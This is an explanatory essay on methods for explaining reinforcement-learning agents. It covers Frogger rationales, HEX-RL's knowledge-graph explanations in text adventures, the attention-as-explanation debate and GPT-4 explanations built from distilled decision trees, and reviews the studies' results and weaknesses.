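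Their solution is to record the expected future during training. Alongside each value $Q(s,a)$, the agent keeps a map $H_{s,a}$ of how often it expects to visit each later state and take each action there, with later visits counting for less. If $R(s',a')$ is the reward for taking action $a'$ in state $s'$, then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H_{s,a}(s',a')\,R(s',a').$$

Yau and colleagues prove that this equation holds throughout training for agents that store their values in a table, as the Frogger agent does, if every entry starts at zero. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks. For a Frogger agent with a small window, the "states" in the map would be 7×7 views, so the map would record which views the agent expects to see.

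Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, take a related approach. Their group, which includes Riedl, trains a separate predictor for each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous staircase. The predictor for source $c$ learns

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a'),$$

where $r^c_{t+1}$ is the reward or penalty from that source alone and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. For example, if the only penalty is 10 points for a staircase three steps away and $\gamma = 0.9$, the staircase has an influence of $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$.

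If a user asks why a robot went down instead of up, the system simulates both routes and compares the influences along them. It might then explain that going up would bring the robot close to the stairs. Participants given these explanations guessed the agent's actions better than those given other standard kinds of explanation.

These explanations are based on the agent's training, unlike the Frogger rationales, since neither Frogger explainer uses the agent's values. But they still don't directly record the decision, because the predictors don't choose the action and the formula assumes that the agent heads towards each source of reward as effectively as possible, even when the source is a staircase it is trying to avoid.

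Both methods also have to run while the agent is training, whereas a rationale generator can be added to an existing agent if someone has collected human explanations to train the generator.

### Quick explanations with something slower behind them

Ehsan and colleagues also reply that, as described earlier, a rationale trades accuracy for speed, and slower explanations can supplement it. That trade-off is reasonable for someone who wants to know roughly what a robot is doing and has no time to study a table of expected visits.

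People have to know when to ask for the slower explanation, but a convincing rationale may make them feel that they already understand. By 2020, Ehsan and Riedl were questioning whether explanations should always encourage people to accept what a system does. They discuss an AI system that orders radiologists' task lists, where a bad ordering could make an emergency patient wait. They suggest that reasonable skepticism might sometimes be a better aim than acceptance.

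### Readers with and without an AI background

Ehsan and Riedl also reported hints in the Frogger studies that people's professional and educational backgrounds affected how confident they were in the agent and how understandable they found it. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *The Who in XAI* with a study much like the 2017 one. The participants were 96 students taking an AI course and 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched three robots cross boulders and lava to fetch supplies. This time a trained Q-learning agent had produced the moves.

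Participants ranked the robots on five qualities. The table compares the robot that gave rationales with the robot that only announced its moves.

| Quality | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Preferred rationales | No significant preference (p = 0.362) |
| Friendliness | Preferred rationales | Preferred rationales |
| Intelligence | Preferred rationales | No significant preference |
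| Willingness to give a second chance | Preferred rationales | No significant preference (p = 0.083) |
| Understandability | Preferred rationales | No significant preference (p = 0.187) |

The 2024 results for people without an AI background are weaker than the 2017 result, even though both studies recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The studies aren't directly comparable, because the 2017 participants ranked overall satisfaction and the 2024 participants were all 25 or younger. But the newer results give reason to doubt that ordinary users strongly prefer a rationale to a plain announcement on any measure except friendliness.

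The researchers compared the two groups directly and found no significant difference in how they ranked the rationale robot (p = 0.323), so the rankings do not show that AI training makes people like rationales more. The groups did differ on the other two robots. People without an AI background ranked the announcements higher than the students did, and the students ranked the numbers higher. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions earlier findings that gender and education affect which explanations people prefer and trust, but says that understanding of these links is limited.

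Some people without an AI background valued the announcements because they could check that the robot did what it said it would. Participants gave the rationale robot some credit for remarks that explained none of its moves, such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!", which they enjoyed.

The reactions to the numerical robot, which displayed its Q values without labels, are more worrying. The students found the numbers less understandable than the announcements, yet they ranked the numerical robot as more intelligent than the announcing one. Many thought they could use the numbers to debug it. One person without an AI background judged it intelligent because they couldn't understand its output.

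The numbers determined the robot's moves, so in that sense they were more faithful than the rationales. But they only show that one action has a higher value than another, not why. People can therefore put too much trust in a faithful output as well as an invented one.

*Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) uses this study to illustrate how explanations can have unintended harmful effects, such as misplaced trust or an exaggerated idea of what a system can do. Complete-view rationales could have these effects if they made a narrow-view agent seem to plan ahead. One participant in 2019 had more confidence in the complete-view agent because "it thinks about future steps". That impression may have been correct at the time, because people were making the moves.

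Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of focused-view and complete-view rationales, so it is still unknown whether these rationales would mislead people about a real agent. A new study could use the Q-learning agent with its 7×7 window and ask readers of each kind of rationale whether the frog would react to a truck four squares away.

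## Text adventures: explaining one step and explaining the whole quest

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of only the current room and types short commands such as "go north" or "take egg". The puzzles, however, can take hundreds of steps. Peng and colleagues built HEX-RL (Hierarchically Explainable Reinforcement Learning), an agent that explains each step as it plays these games and afterward picks out the steps that mattered for reaching the goal. The researchers call it "inherently explainable" because it draws its explanations from the same internal record of the world that it uses to choose actions. The Frogger explainers, by contrast, were separate networks trained on what players said.

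### Turning room descriptions into a graph

HEX-RL stores what it reads as a knowledge graph, a collection of facts called triples in the form ⟨subject, relation, object⟩, such as ⟨egg, in, forest⟩. To find them, the agent asks questions such as "What am I carrying?" of ALBERT, a language model that Peng and colleagues trained further on questions about text games. The relation comes from the question and the object from the answer, so if ALBERT answers "knife", the graph gains ⟨player, has, knife⟩. The agent then merges the new facts with its graph from the previous step, so the graph records what the agent has learned since the game began.

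The facts from the current step also go into four smaller graphs, which cover the attributes of objects, the player's inventory, the objects in the room, and other information such as location. The step-by-step commentary draws only on these four graphs. So HEX-RL can act on something it read twenty rooms ago, but its commentary can include that fact only if it still holds at the current step, such as the fact that the player is carrying a lamp.

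The full graph also limits which commands the agent can give. A typical game accepts about 200 command patterns and 700 words, which makes roughly 98 million possible commands. HEX-RL fills the blanks in a pattern only with objects already in its graph, so it could not choose "take egg" without first recording the egg there.

### Explaining one step

To choose an action, the agent first combines the game's text and the full graph into a list of numbers, $q$. It also turns each of the four smaller graphs into a list of numbers, $g_i$. An attention mechanism like the one in the Frogger networks then gives each smaller graph a weight. Leaving out some constants, the calculation is

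$$\alpha = \text{softmax}\big(W \tanh(W_g g + W_q q)\big), \qquad v = q + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i g_i,$$

where the $W$s are numbers the network learns and softmax turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The agent chooses its action from $v$. In the real network, every item within a smaller graph has its own weights, so the agent can rank individual facts as well as whole graphs.

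To write the explanation, the system looks up the triples for the items with the largest weights and turns them into sentences using templates. The triple ⟨player, has, object⟩ becomes "I have object", and ⟨object, is, attribute⟩ becomes "Object is attribute".

In one example from *Zork*, the agent has climbed a tree and reads about a jeweled egg in a bird's nest. It chooses "take egg", and the explanation is "egg is interactable". This is grounded, and a reader can infer from it that the action will probably involve the egg. But the description also mentions a clasp on the egg, and "egg is interactable" would explain opening the egg just as well as taking it. It also doesn't explain why the agent would want the egg.

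Explanations of movement are often worse. When the agent went west in a library's rare books room, the explanation was "I am in the Rare Books now." Peng and colleagues count this as a failure. They attribute such failures to reasons that don't fit any kind of fact the graph stores, and to errors by the model that extracts the facts.

Some of those mistakes are easy to miss. In one example presented as a success, the agent's command in the kitchen is "open bottle" and the explanation includes "I have bottle," but the room description puts the bottle on the table. The explanation seems to match the agent's graph but is wrong about the game. If the false fact influenced the agent's choice, the explanation could be faithful without being grounded.

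### Explaining the whole quest

The explanation "egg is interactable" covers one step at most. Similarly, the template could produce "lamp is interactable" for the lamp in *Zork*, but it could not produce anything about the dark place where the player will need it. To find longer-range reasons, Peng and colleagues had the trained agent play each game another 300 times, saved every step, and passed the steps through three filters.

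The first, a Bayesian filter, looks for steps that depend on each other. For an earlier step $A$ and a later step $B$, it estimates

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{\text{runs containing both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{runs containing } B}.$$

Suppose the agent takes the egg in 120 of the 300 runs and then opens it in 40 of those. (These counts are invented, but Peng and colleagues give the resulting probability of 1.) Then $P(\text{take egg} \mid \text{open egg}) = 40/40 = 1$, which suggests that the agent must take the egg before opening it. The reverse probability is only $40/120$, or about 0.33. The system can therefore give "open egg" as a reason for "take egg". It works backwards from the goal in this way, keeping steps whose probability is above 0.5.

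A high probability doesn't prove that one step depends on the other. If the agent opened the mailbox at the start of every run, the formula would also give $P(\text{open mailbox} \mid \text{open egg}) = 1$, even though opening the egg doesn't depend on opening the mailbox. A trained agent tends to repeat the same actions across runs, so there could be many coincidences like this.

The second filter uses CALM, a language model trained on transcripts of people playing text games. The system gives CALM the earlier step and the situation at the later one, and keeps the later step only if CALM suggests the action the agent took. Peng and colleagues hoped this would make the explanations more natural, since it favors actions a human player would likely take. The filter should therefore help make explanations plausible, but it could also remove a step that mattered to the agent if that step would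 seem odd to a person.

The third, semantic filter keeps a pair of steps if their actions or graphs include the same object, as "take egg" and "open egg" do, or if both happen in the same place. It also keeps steps that earned points or that the agent expected to have unusually good or bad results.

In one example, the agent starts in the kitchen and its goal is to take the egg. It makes four moves to reach the nest and then takes the egg. The quest-level explanation keeps only the last two steps, climbing the tree and taking the egg. It consists of the room descriptions and commands for those steps, so it is closer to an edited transcript than to a sentence that gives a reason.

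The filters should work well for the lamp if the saved runs go far enough. Every run that gets through the dark place would include picking up the lamp, so the probability would be 1. But if the agent never gets that far, the runs contain nothing that could explain the lamp. This is a serious limit for a weak player. In the game *Deephome*, HEX-RL scored 1 point out of 300, so it completed very little of the quest that the filters could explain.

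Even with good data, the filters identify what a step was useful for, which may differ from why the agent took it. An agent could pick up the lamp because it has learned to pick up everything. It would still need the lamp later, so the explanation would be the same as if it had picked up the lamp for that purpose.

### Missing steps and multiple routes

The filters can also drop necessary steps. In an example from the game *Library*, the agent unlocks the door of the rare books room with a key, wanders into a computer lab and back, opens the door, goes in and takes a book. The explanation sensibly leaves out the computer lab, but it also leaves out the key, so a reader who followed it would find the door locked.

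Peng and colleagues report a more general problem when many paths lead to the same state. In *Zork*, for example, the player can reach the window behind the house by several routes. The explanation for opening the window kept only one of the run's eight steps, "open window".

This follows from the formula. If the agent uses four routes equally often, each route appears in a quarter of the runs that reach the window. The steps particular to a route then have a probability of 0.25, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so the filter removes them all, even though the agent had to take one of the routes. The researchers conclude that the explanations get worse as a game offers more choices, which is unfortunate because those are the games where a reader most needs help seeing the plan.

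### Scores and reader studies

Peng and colleagues tested HEX-RL on nine games from Jericho, a standard collection of text adventures. A version that earned extra reward for discovering new facts averaged 28.2% of the available points at the end of training, against 30.8% for Q\*BERT, an earlier agent that also built its graph by answering questions. Its best scores during the same period were slightly higher than Q\*BERT's, at 35.8% against 34.9%. So making the agent explain itself reduced its performance little, if at all.

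In the first reader study, 40 people compared HEX-RL's step-by-step graph explanations with ones that quoted whichever part of the game's text received the most attention. For "take egg", the quotation was "In the birds nest is a large egg encrusted with precious jewels." Each person saw 10 pairs from a pool of 60, covering three games. Most said the graph explanations gave them more confidence in the agent's choice, seemed more human and helped them understand the choice better. All three results were statistically significant. People who preferred the quotations found them intuitive but often incoherent, and thought the graph explanations were more robotic.

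Answers to the three questions were closely correlated (0.89 between human-likeness and understanding), so people may largely have been reporting which explanation they liked. Both kinds of explanation also relied on attention weights. The study is good evidence that tidy facts read better than fragments of description, but it doesn't test whether either kind of explanation was faithful.

In a second study, people read a whole run with its goal and rated the step-by-step and quest-level explanations on five-point scales. The quest-level explanations scored significantly higher only for helping people understand why the agent took that sequence of actions given the goal. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in confidence, human-likeness, readability or general understandability. In the Frogger study, by contrast, most participants preferred the explainer with the wider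 context on every question. Removing irrelevant steps seems to help people connect the actions to the goal, which the step-by-step commentary doesn't do as well, but it doesn't seem to improve much else.

The researchers also checked whether they needed all three filters, with 30 new participants in each comparison. Adding CALM to the Bayesian filter improved confidence and understandability, and adding the semantic filter improved confidence, understandability, and human-likeness.

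### Does attention show what caused a choice?

The claim that HEX-RL is inherently explainable depends heavily on its attention weights. Peng and colleagues say that the facts with the largest weights most influenced the action. When the team built HEX-RL, researchers already disagreed about whether attention weights could support that kind of claim.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks that classify texts or answer questions. They reasoned that if attention shows which words were responsible for an output, then moving it to different words should change the output. Words with large attention weights should also matter by other measures, such as how much the output changes when you delete them.

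Neither held consistently. On a set of movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a standard measure of importance was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. For one negative review, the network weighted the word "waste" heavily. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasized "was" instead and gave almost the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

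This can happen because the networks mix information from the whole text into the numbers for each word before applying attention. If the numbers for "waste" and "was" end up nearly identical, shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the weighted sum. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that didn't mix words this way, the correlation on the movie reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding alternative attention weights for one text at a time proves little, because the component that computes the weights is trained with the rest of the network and might never produce those alternatives. They also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one.

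To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then used each set of attention weights in a simpler network that processed each word separately. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, the simple network scored 0.753 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that networks with different attention can make the same predictions, so anyone looking for one true, faithful account should be cautious.

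Later work hasn't settled the argument. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended that people who want faithful importance scores use methods designed to measure them. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) chose tasks where attention agreed with other measures of importance, and concluded from studies with people that attention still failed as an explanation. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that the debate would continue.

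These experiments didn't involve game-playing agents, but there are reasons to apply the same caution to HEX-RL. Its graph network also mixes information between connected items before the agent computes the weights. And in the formula for $v$, the term $q$ reaches the decision without passing through the attention over the four smaller graphs. For example, a simplified agent might add up points for each action. If $q$ gives "take egg" a lead of 3 points over "climb down" and the fact ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩ adds 0.2, the agent would take the egg with or without that fact. The explanation would still be "egg is interactable" if that fact had the largest attention weight.

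Wiegreffe and Pinter also suggest checking whether a network needs attention at all, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Q\*BERT lacks HEX-RL's attention over smaller graphs and scored slightly higher on average. The agents differ in other ways, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests the attention weights may not matter much to how well HEX-RL plays.

A direct test would delete ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩ from the graph and check whether the agent still takes the egg. The experimenter would have to leave the egg in the graph, because otherwise the rule limiting which objects a command can mention would block the action. Peng and colleagues report no such test. "Inherently explainable" fairly describes the agent's memory, which people can read and which influences its choices, but it is too strong for the claim that a particular fact caused a particular choice.

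### Language models on the same games

HEX-RL and its scores are now out of date. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on the language model Gemini 3 Flash on eight of the same nine games. The agent keeps notes between attempts, and the scores below average the last 5 of its 50 attempts at each game. The testing conditions differ from HEX-RL's, so the comparison is rough.

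| Game | Maximum score | HEX-RL | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 350 | 30.2 | 73.0 |
| *Detective* | 360 | 276.9 | 322.0 |
| *Balances* | 51 | 10.0 | 23.0 |
| *Pentari* | 70 | 44.7 | 46.0 |
| *Ztuu* | 100 | 5.1 | 29.0 |
| *Ludicorp* | 150 | 17.6 | 58.8 |
| *Deephome* | 300 | 1.0 | 103.4 |
| *Temple* | 35 | 7.6 | 20.8 |

APEX's notes include a map of milestones, with links that show which ones have to come first. In *Deephome*, for example, restoring the city's power requires getting rid of a phantom and finding a pickaxe. This is the kind of dependency that HEX-RL's filters tried to recover after the game, but APEX uses it to decide what to do next. Each milestone $m$ receives credit

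$$G_m = r_m + \gamma \sum_{n} G_n,$$

where $r_m$ is the reward for the milestone itself, $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1, and the sum covers the milestones attempted in that game that $m$ directly makes possible. Suppose taking a lamp earns nothing, crossing a dark cellar earns 25 points, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The lamp gets a credit of $0.9 \times 25 = 22.5$, and anyone can trace that number along a named link to the cellar. The Q values in Frogger gave no such indication of where their value came from.

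The links also affect how the agent plays. When Li and colleagues replaced the map with a plain list of milestones, the *Zork I* score fell from 73.0 to 52.1. They designed the map to improve play and didn't test it as an explanation, but it looks like a better starting point for explaining a quest than counting which steps occur together. It wouldn't explain every choice. The agent always tries new milestones first, so the faithful reason for some choices would just be that it hadn't tried that milestone yet, and it chooses among the others partly at random.

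Other language-model agents write a reason before every command. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, had models do this in 25 classic adventures, with the entire history of the game available to them. The best of them, GPT-5, got 37.8% of the way through the games on average, or 70.0% with the official hint booklets. As the histories grew longer, models often misremembered them. In *Zork I*, models believed they had dropped a matchbook in the studio when they had left it in another room. An explainer can evidently have the whole history and still hallucinate about it. (Whether reasons that models write for themselves are faithful is a further question, which researchers have studied in poker and social deduction games.)

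Newer models play much better. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark updated since publication, tested the strongest recent models on 54 Jericho games. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24.9% of the available points after 100 steps and 66.9% after 500. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 20.0% and 57.0%. Following a walkthrough, a published list of the right commands, gives 58.2% after 100 steps and 95.8% after 500.

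Some of this success comes from memory. On its first step in *Zork I*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". If a model like that picks up the lamp, the faithful explanation may be that a walkthrough in its training data included that step. An explainer that had only the room description and the earlier moves in the game could only make a plausible guess, such as that the lamp will be needed in dark places.

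Models can also solve adventures they are unlikely to have seen. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room game that its developer built from scratch to test new models. An agent using Claude Opus 5 was the first to solve it. One puzzle requires the player to find a crank handle in one room and carry it to a mechanism in another. The handle poses the same problem for an explainer as *Zork*'s lamp, but the agent is much less likely to have picked it up because it remembered a walkthrough.

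## Search and rescue: explaining a move from a few decision rules

The Frogger explainers needed thousands of remarks from human players, and HEX-RL can explain only its own moves. Xijia Zhang, Joseph Campbell and colleagues wanted a method that works for any agent, however it is built, using only a record of what the agent observed and did. Their system trains a simple decision tree to copy the agent, finds the rules that lead the tree to a particular move, and gives those rules to a language model, which writes the explanation.

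*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. Two months later, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested it more thoroughly. A 2025 version added a test of whether the explanations help people predict the agent's next move.

### Two robots and a shared map

The main test world is a simulated disaster site with 20 rooms in a grid. An engineer robot can remove rubble, and a medic robot can rescue victims, some of whom are under the rubble. Each robot perceives only the room it is in, but both remember every room they have visited and instantly share what they find. They therefore act on a joint map of where the robots are, which rooms they have explored, and where they have found rubble and victims.

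The map makes it easier to explain a move from a local view, because the explainer can mention rubble the engineer found ten moves ago even if the current room contains no trace of it. Unlike the full board in Frogger, the map gives the explainer no hidden facts to cite, since it leaves out victims the robots haven't uncovered yet.

The robots follow one of three strategies. A search robot visits every room before going back for rubble and victims. A rescue robot deals with rubble and victims as soon as it finds them. A "fixed" robot moves in a set pattern and ignores everything else. (*Understanding Your Agent* calls the first two strategies "explore" and "exploit".)

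For the accuracy tests, the researchers wrote these strategies by hand, so they knew what each robot was trying to do and could mark an explanation right or wrong. Nobody could do that in the Frogger studies. But a tree can probably copy a hand-written strategy more easily than it can copy a trained neural network, and neural networks are the agents that most need explaining.

### Copying the robot with a decision tree

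A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Here each question is about one fact on the map, such as whether room (2, 2) contains rubble, and each endpoint, or leaf, is an action. Training a simple model to imitate a complicated one is called distillation. If $\pi^*$ is the robot's policy, $s$ is the map and $a$ is the action the robot took, the goal is to find the tree

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi^*}\big[L(s, a, \pi)\big].$$

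$\Pi$ is the set of trees the researchers allow, such as those below a certain depth. $L$ is a penalty for choosing a different action than the robot did. The best tree has the lowest average penalty over the situations the robot gets into.

A tree trained only on recordings can make a mistake that leads to a situation the recordings never covered. Even if it matches the original policy's action 95% of the time, it has only about a 36% chance of copying 20 moves in a row, assuming its mistakes are independent. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The tree controls the robots for a while, and the original policy supplies the action it would have taken in each situation that comes up. Those examples join the training data for the next tree, and the cycle repeats.

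Using DAgger stretches the claim that the method needs only observed states and actions. DAgger doesn't require access to the policy's internals, but it does require running the policy in new situations. That isn't possible if the robot has broken down and only its log remains. The September 2023 version learned from recorded runs alone, so it would still work in that case.

The finished trees matched the search engineer's action 83% of the time and the rescue engineer's 96%. For the medic the figures were 88% and 87%, and for the fixed strategy they were 100%. The 2025 version also includes tests on Pac-Man and on BabyAI, a grid world where the agent has to reach a red ball. The trees matched 78% of actions in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI.

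When the tree predicts a different move from the one the robot makes, the system gives no explanation. That is sensible, but it leaves about one in six of the search engineer's moves unexplained, and more than one in five of Pac-Man's. These may well be the moves a user most wants explained.

Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the mismatch to the tree having no memory of its own. In an invented example, a robot picks one of two equally distant rooms and keeps heading there. Halfway along, the map may not show which room the robot picked, so a tree whose only input is the map will sometimes choose the wrong direction.

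### Turning 32 rules into a sentence

To explain a move, the system starts at the top of the tree and answers each question from the current map until it reaches a leaf. These answers are the decision path. Templates turn them into plain statements such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". The language model, GPT-4 in most of the tests, receives these statements along with a description of the game, a note on what the rules mean, and three examples with explanations by a human expert.

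One of these examples has 32 rules. Only three are positive: two rooms contain rubble and one has been explored. The other 29 are negative, and 13 of those just rule out rooms where the engineer might be. The action is a move east to room (1, 2). The expert cites only one rule, that there is rubble in room (2, 2), and suggests that the engineer may be on its way to remove it.

That explanation is reasonable, but the path doesn't include the robot's goal, so the writer has to infer it from the facts the tree supplies. The expert assumed the robot was heading for the nearer pile of rubble, but a robot going to the other pile, in room (3, 4), could also start by moving east.

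The system also draws conclusions from what the path leaves out. In the September 2023 version, GPT-4 was instructed that something important missing from the path might not matter to the agent. When a user asked why the medic had ignored a victim in room (2, 2), GPT-4 answered that either the observation had missed the victim or the medic hadn't considered them, which could be a flaw in the medic's decision-making.

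That inference is correct for a search robot, which ignores victims until it has seen every room. But a tree can also leave out a question because an earlier answer settled it. For example, the map never shows rubble and a victim in the same room. Once the answers along a path show that a room contains a victim, a question about rubble there would be redundant, and leaving it out doesn't mean that the robot ignores rubble.

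### The ambiguous move east

Zhang and colleagues designed the site so that different strategies sometimes produce the same move. In their illustration, the engineer is in room (1, 0) and goes east. A search robot would do this to reach an unexplored room, and a rescue robot to reach rubble. Their next moves differ, but until then nobody can tell from the map and the action which robot it is.

The search robot's decision path consists mostly of rules about whether rooms have been explored, while the rescue robot's consists of rules about rubble. The researchers compared giving GPT-4 these paths with giving it examples of the robot's past observations and actions, and with giving it nothing about the robot's usual behavior. The table shows how often GPT-4's explanations of ambiguous moves identified the right strategy.

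| What GPT-4 received about the robot's behavior | Rescue robot | Search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of past moves | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 explanations, so the difference between 60% and 70% means little, but the difference between 18 correct explanations and none is far too large to be chance. GPT-4 tends to assume that the robot will go for the rubble, and examples of past moves didn't change that. It made the same assumption about the fixed robot, whose strategy it identified 80% of the time when given the path, 5% when given examples and 0% when given neither.

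However, the prompts printed with the 2025 paper favored the path condition. The prompt for that condition listed the rules in English and warned GPT-4 that the agent might not be acting optimally. The prompts for the other two conditions gave the map as ones and zeros and did not include the warning. The first paper treats searching before rescuing as suboptimal, so the warning was a useful hint. Including it in all three prompts would have been a fairer test of what the rules contribute.

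The examples of past moves were also at a disadvantage that has since largely disappeared. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues could fit only five into GPT-4's input. The 2025 paper reports roughly 440 tokens per observation, so a model that accepts a million tokens could take more than 2,000 examples. It might then infer from them alone that the robot walks past rubble until it has seen every room.

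People make the same assumption as GPT-4. *Understanding Your Agent* reports a small study in which ten participants could ask the language model follow-up questions about its explanations. They often expected the robot to deal with rubble and victims immediately. When the robot searched first instead, its moves surprised them and they found the questions useful, but they didn't when it acted as they expected. So a reader is unlikely to catch an explanation that wrongly assumes rescue, because the reader probably assumed it too.

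### Knowing the strategy without knowing the destination

The researchers also sorted moves by whether the robot would reach or complete its goal on its next step (a short-term goal) or later (a long-term goal). For each explanation, they checked whether GPT-4 had identified the strategy, the kind of target (rubble, a victim or an unexplored room) and the exact target. These are the results with the decision path.

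| Robot and situation | Strategy | Kind of target | Exact target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, short-term | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rescue, long-term | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Search, short-term | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Search, long-term | 90% | 75% | 25% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 80% | 35% |

When the search robot's destination was more than a step away, GPT-4 nearly always identified that the robot was exploring but named the right room only a quarter of the time, probably because several rooms were unexplored and the path didn't show which one the robot was heading for. An explanation like "the engineer moves east to reach the unexplored room (3, 0)" can therefore be right about the strategy but wrong about the room, the detail that sounds most precise.

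For long-term rescue goals, examples of past moves did slightly better than the path at identifying the strategy and kind of target (75% and 80%). The researchers think rescue paths are harder to interpret because they check for rubble and unexplored rooms together, whereas search paths first check whether all the rooms have been explored and then consider rubble. They call long-term rescue the only exception to the path's advantage, but their table shows another in short-term search goals, where GPT-4 named the exact target in 70% of cases with the path, 95% with examples and 90% with neither. When the robot is one step from an unexplored room, the map alone makes the destination fairly obvious.

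### Why the explanations failed to predict the next move

The researchers then tested next-action prediction with GPT-4 as the reader, asking it to use the explanation it had just written to predict the robot's next action.

| Robot and situation | Decision path | Examples of past moves | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue, short-term | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 85% | 80% | 80% |
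| Search, long-term | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Search, short-term | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 5% | 30% |

The path gave the best predictions in five of the six situations, but for short-term rescue goals it was worse than giving GPT-4 no information about the robot's behavior. The explanations of those same moves had all been correct, including the exact target.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the path being local, meaning that it contains only the rules behind the current action. In an invented example, the engineer is in a room full of rubble. The rules on the path establish that the room contains rubble, and the action is to remove it. "The engineer removes the rubble because there is rubble here" fully explains this move. The next move depends on where the nearest remaining rubble is, which did not need to be checked to choose the current action. The other two prompts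 included the whole map, so GPT-4 could find the next pile there.

A second score, for identifying the reason for the robot's next action, supports this account. For short-term rescue goals, GPT-4 identified the reason 75% of the time. So it often predicted that the engineer would look for more rubble but not which way the engineer would go.

The search robot's predictions stayed more accurate after a short-term goal, at 80%. Its decision paths include the exploration status of many rooms, so they probably cover, by chance, some that the robot still has to visit.

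The researchers suggest giving the language model the current observation as well as the path. This would supply the missing information about rubble, but they didn't test it. Given the full map, GPT-4 might again rely on its own assumptions about what a sensible robot would do. The change would have to raise the 40% without lowering the 90% for ambiguous search moves.

The results for the fixed robot show that next-action prediction can give a higher score to an explainer that misses the agent's strategy than to one that identifies it. With examples of past moves, GPT-4 identified the strategy in only 5% of explanations but predicted 65% of the robot's next actions. It had detected that the robot moved north and south, and the edges of the grid ruled out some of the remaining options. With the path, it identified the strategy in 80% of explanations but predicted only 40% of the next actions.

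### Better predictions, but no clear preference

For the 2025 study, the researchers recruited 29 people, mostly university students. The participants watched a robot without knowing its strategy and predicted its next move. Then they read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation was one of four kinds:

- a path-based explanation from the language model
- a state-based explanation, for which the model had received examples of past moves
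- a template that simply listed the rules on the path
- an explanation by a human expert.

People predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with the state-based ones, the template, or no explanation. The paper reports the differences as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of correct predictions for each wrong one. An odds ratio of 4 would raise someone's accuracy from 50% (odds of 1) to 80% (odds of 4).

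Unfortunately, the paper's main text and its appendix assign the same three ratios to different comparisons.

| Path-based explanations compared with | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| State-based explanations | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Template | 18.1 | 4.0 |

The mix-up makes it harder to tell whether a poor explanation is worse than none, but dividing the ratios gives a rough idea. The odds of a correct prediction with a state-based explanation were about 0.28 times the odds with no explanation on the main text's figures (4.0/14.2), and about 0.78 times on the appendix's (14.2/18.1). So state-based explanations appear to have made people's predictions worse on either set of figures, though the second difference is small enough to be chance. Template explanations made predictions much worse on the main text's figures (0.22 times the odds) and much better on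 the appendix's (3.5 times). The paper doesn't report a direct test of either type of explanation against no explanation.

State-based explanations could plausibly mislead people. GPT-4 usually wrote them as if the robot were rescuing, and someone who thought a search robot was rescuing would expect it to stop for rubble.

In a separate task, participants saw pairs of explanations and rated which was more helpful. They preferred the path-based explanations to the template but not to the state-based ones, even though they had made worse predictions with the state-based ones. In interviews, some admitted that a state-based explanation didn't fit what the robot was doing, but they liked it as much or more because it could have been true of a robot with another strategy. This is the clearest evidence so far that helpfulness ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in how much explanations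 help people.

Participants also preferred the human expert's explanations to the path-based ones. The two kinds didn't differ significantly in how often they led to correct predictions, but that test rested on 16 cases where one kind did and the other didn't. That is too few to rule out a real difference, although the paper concludes that the two perform equally well.

Preferences also differed between studies. In the first 2023 study, 32 people didn't prefer the expert's explanations to the path-based ones. The 40 people in the second study didn't either, and they preferred the path-based explanations to the state-based ones. The 2025 participants differed on both points. The studies used different response scales and samples, so it isn't clear which result to believe. The prediction results seem a better basis for judging the method.

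### Hallucinations that readers miss

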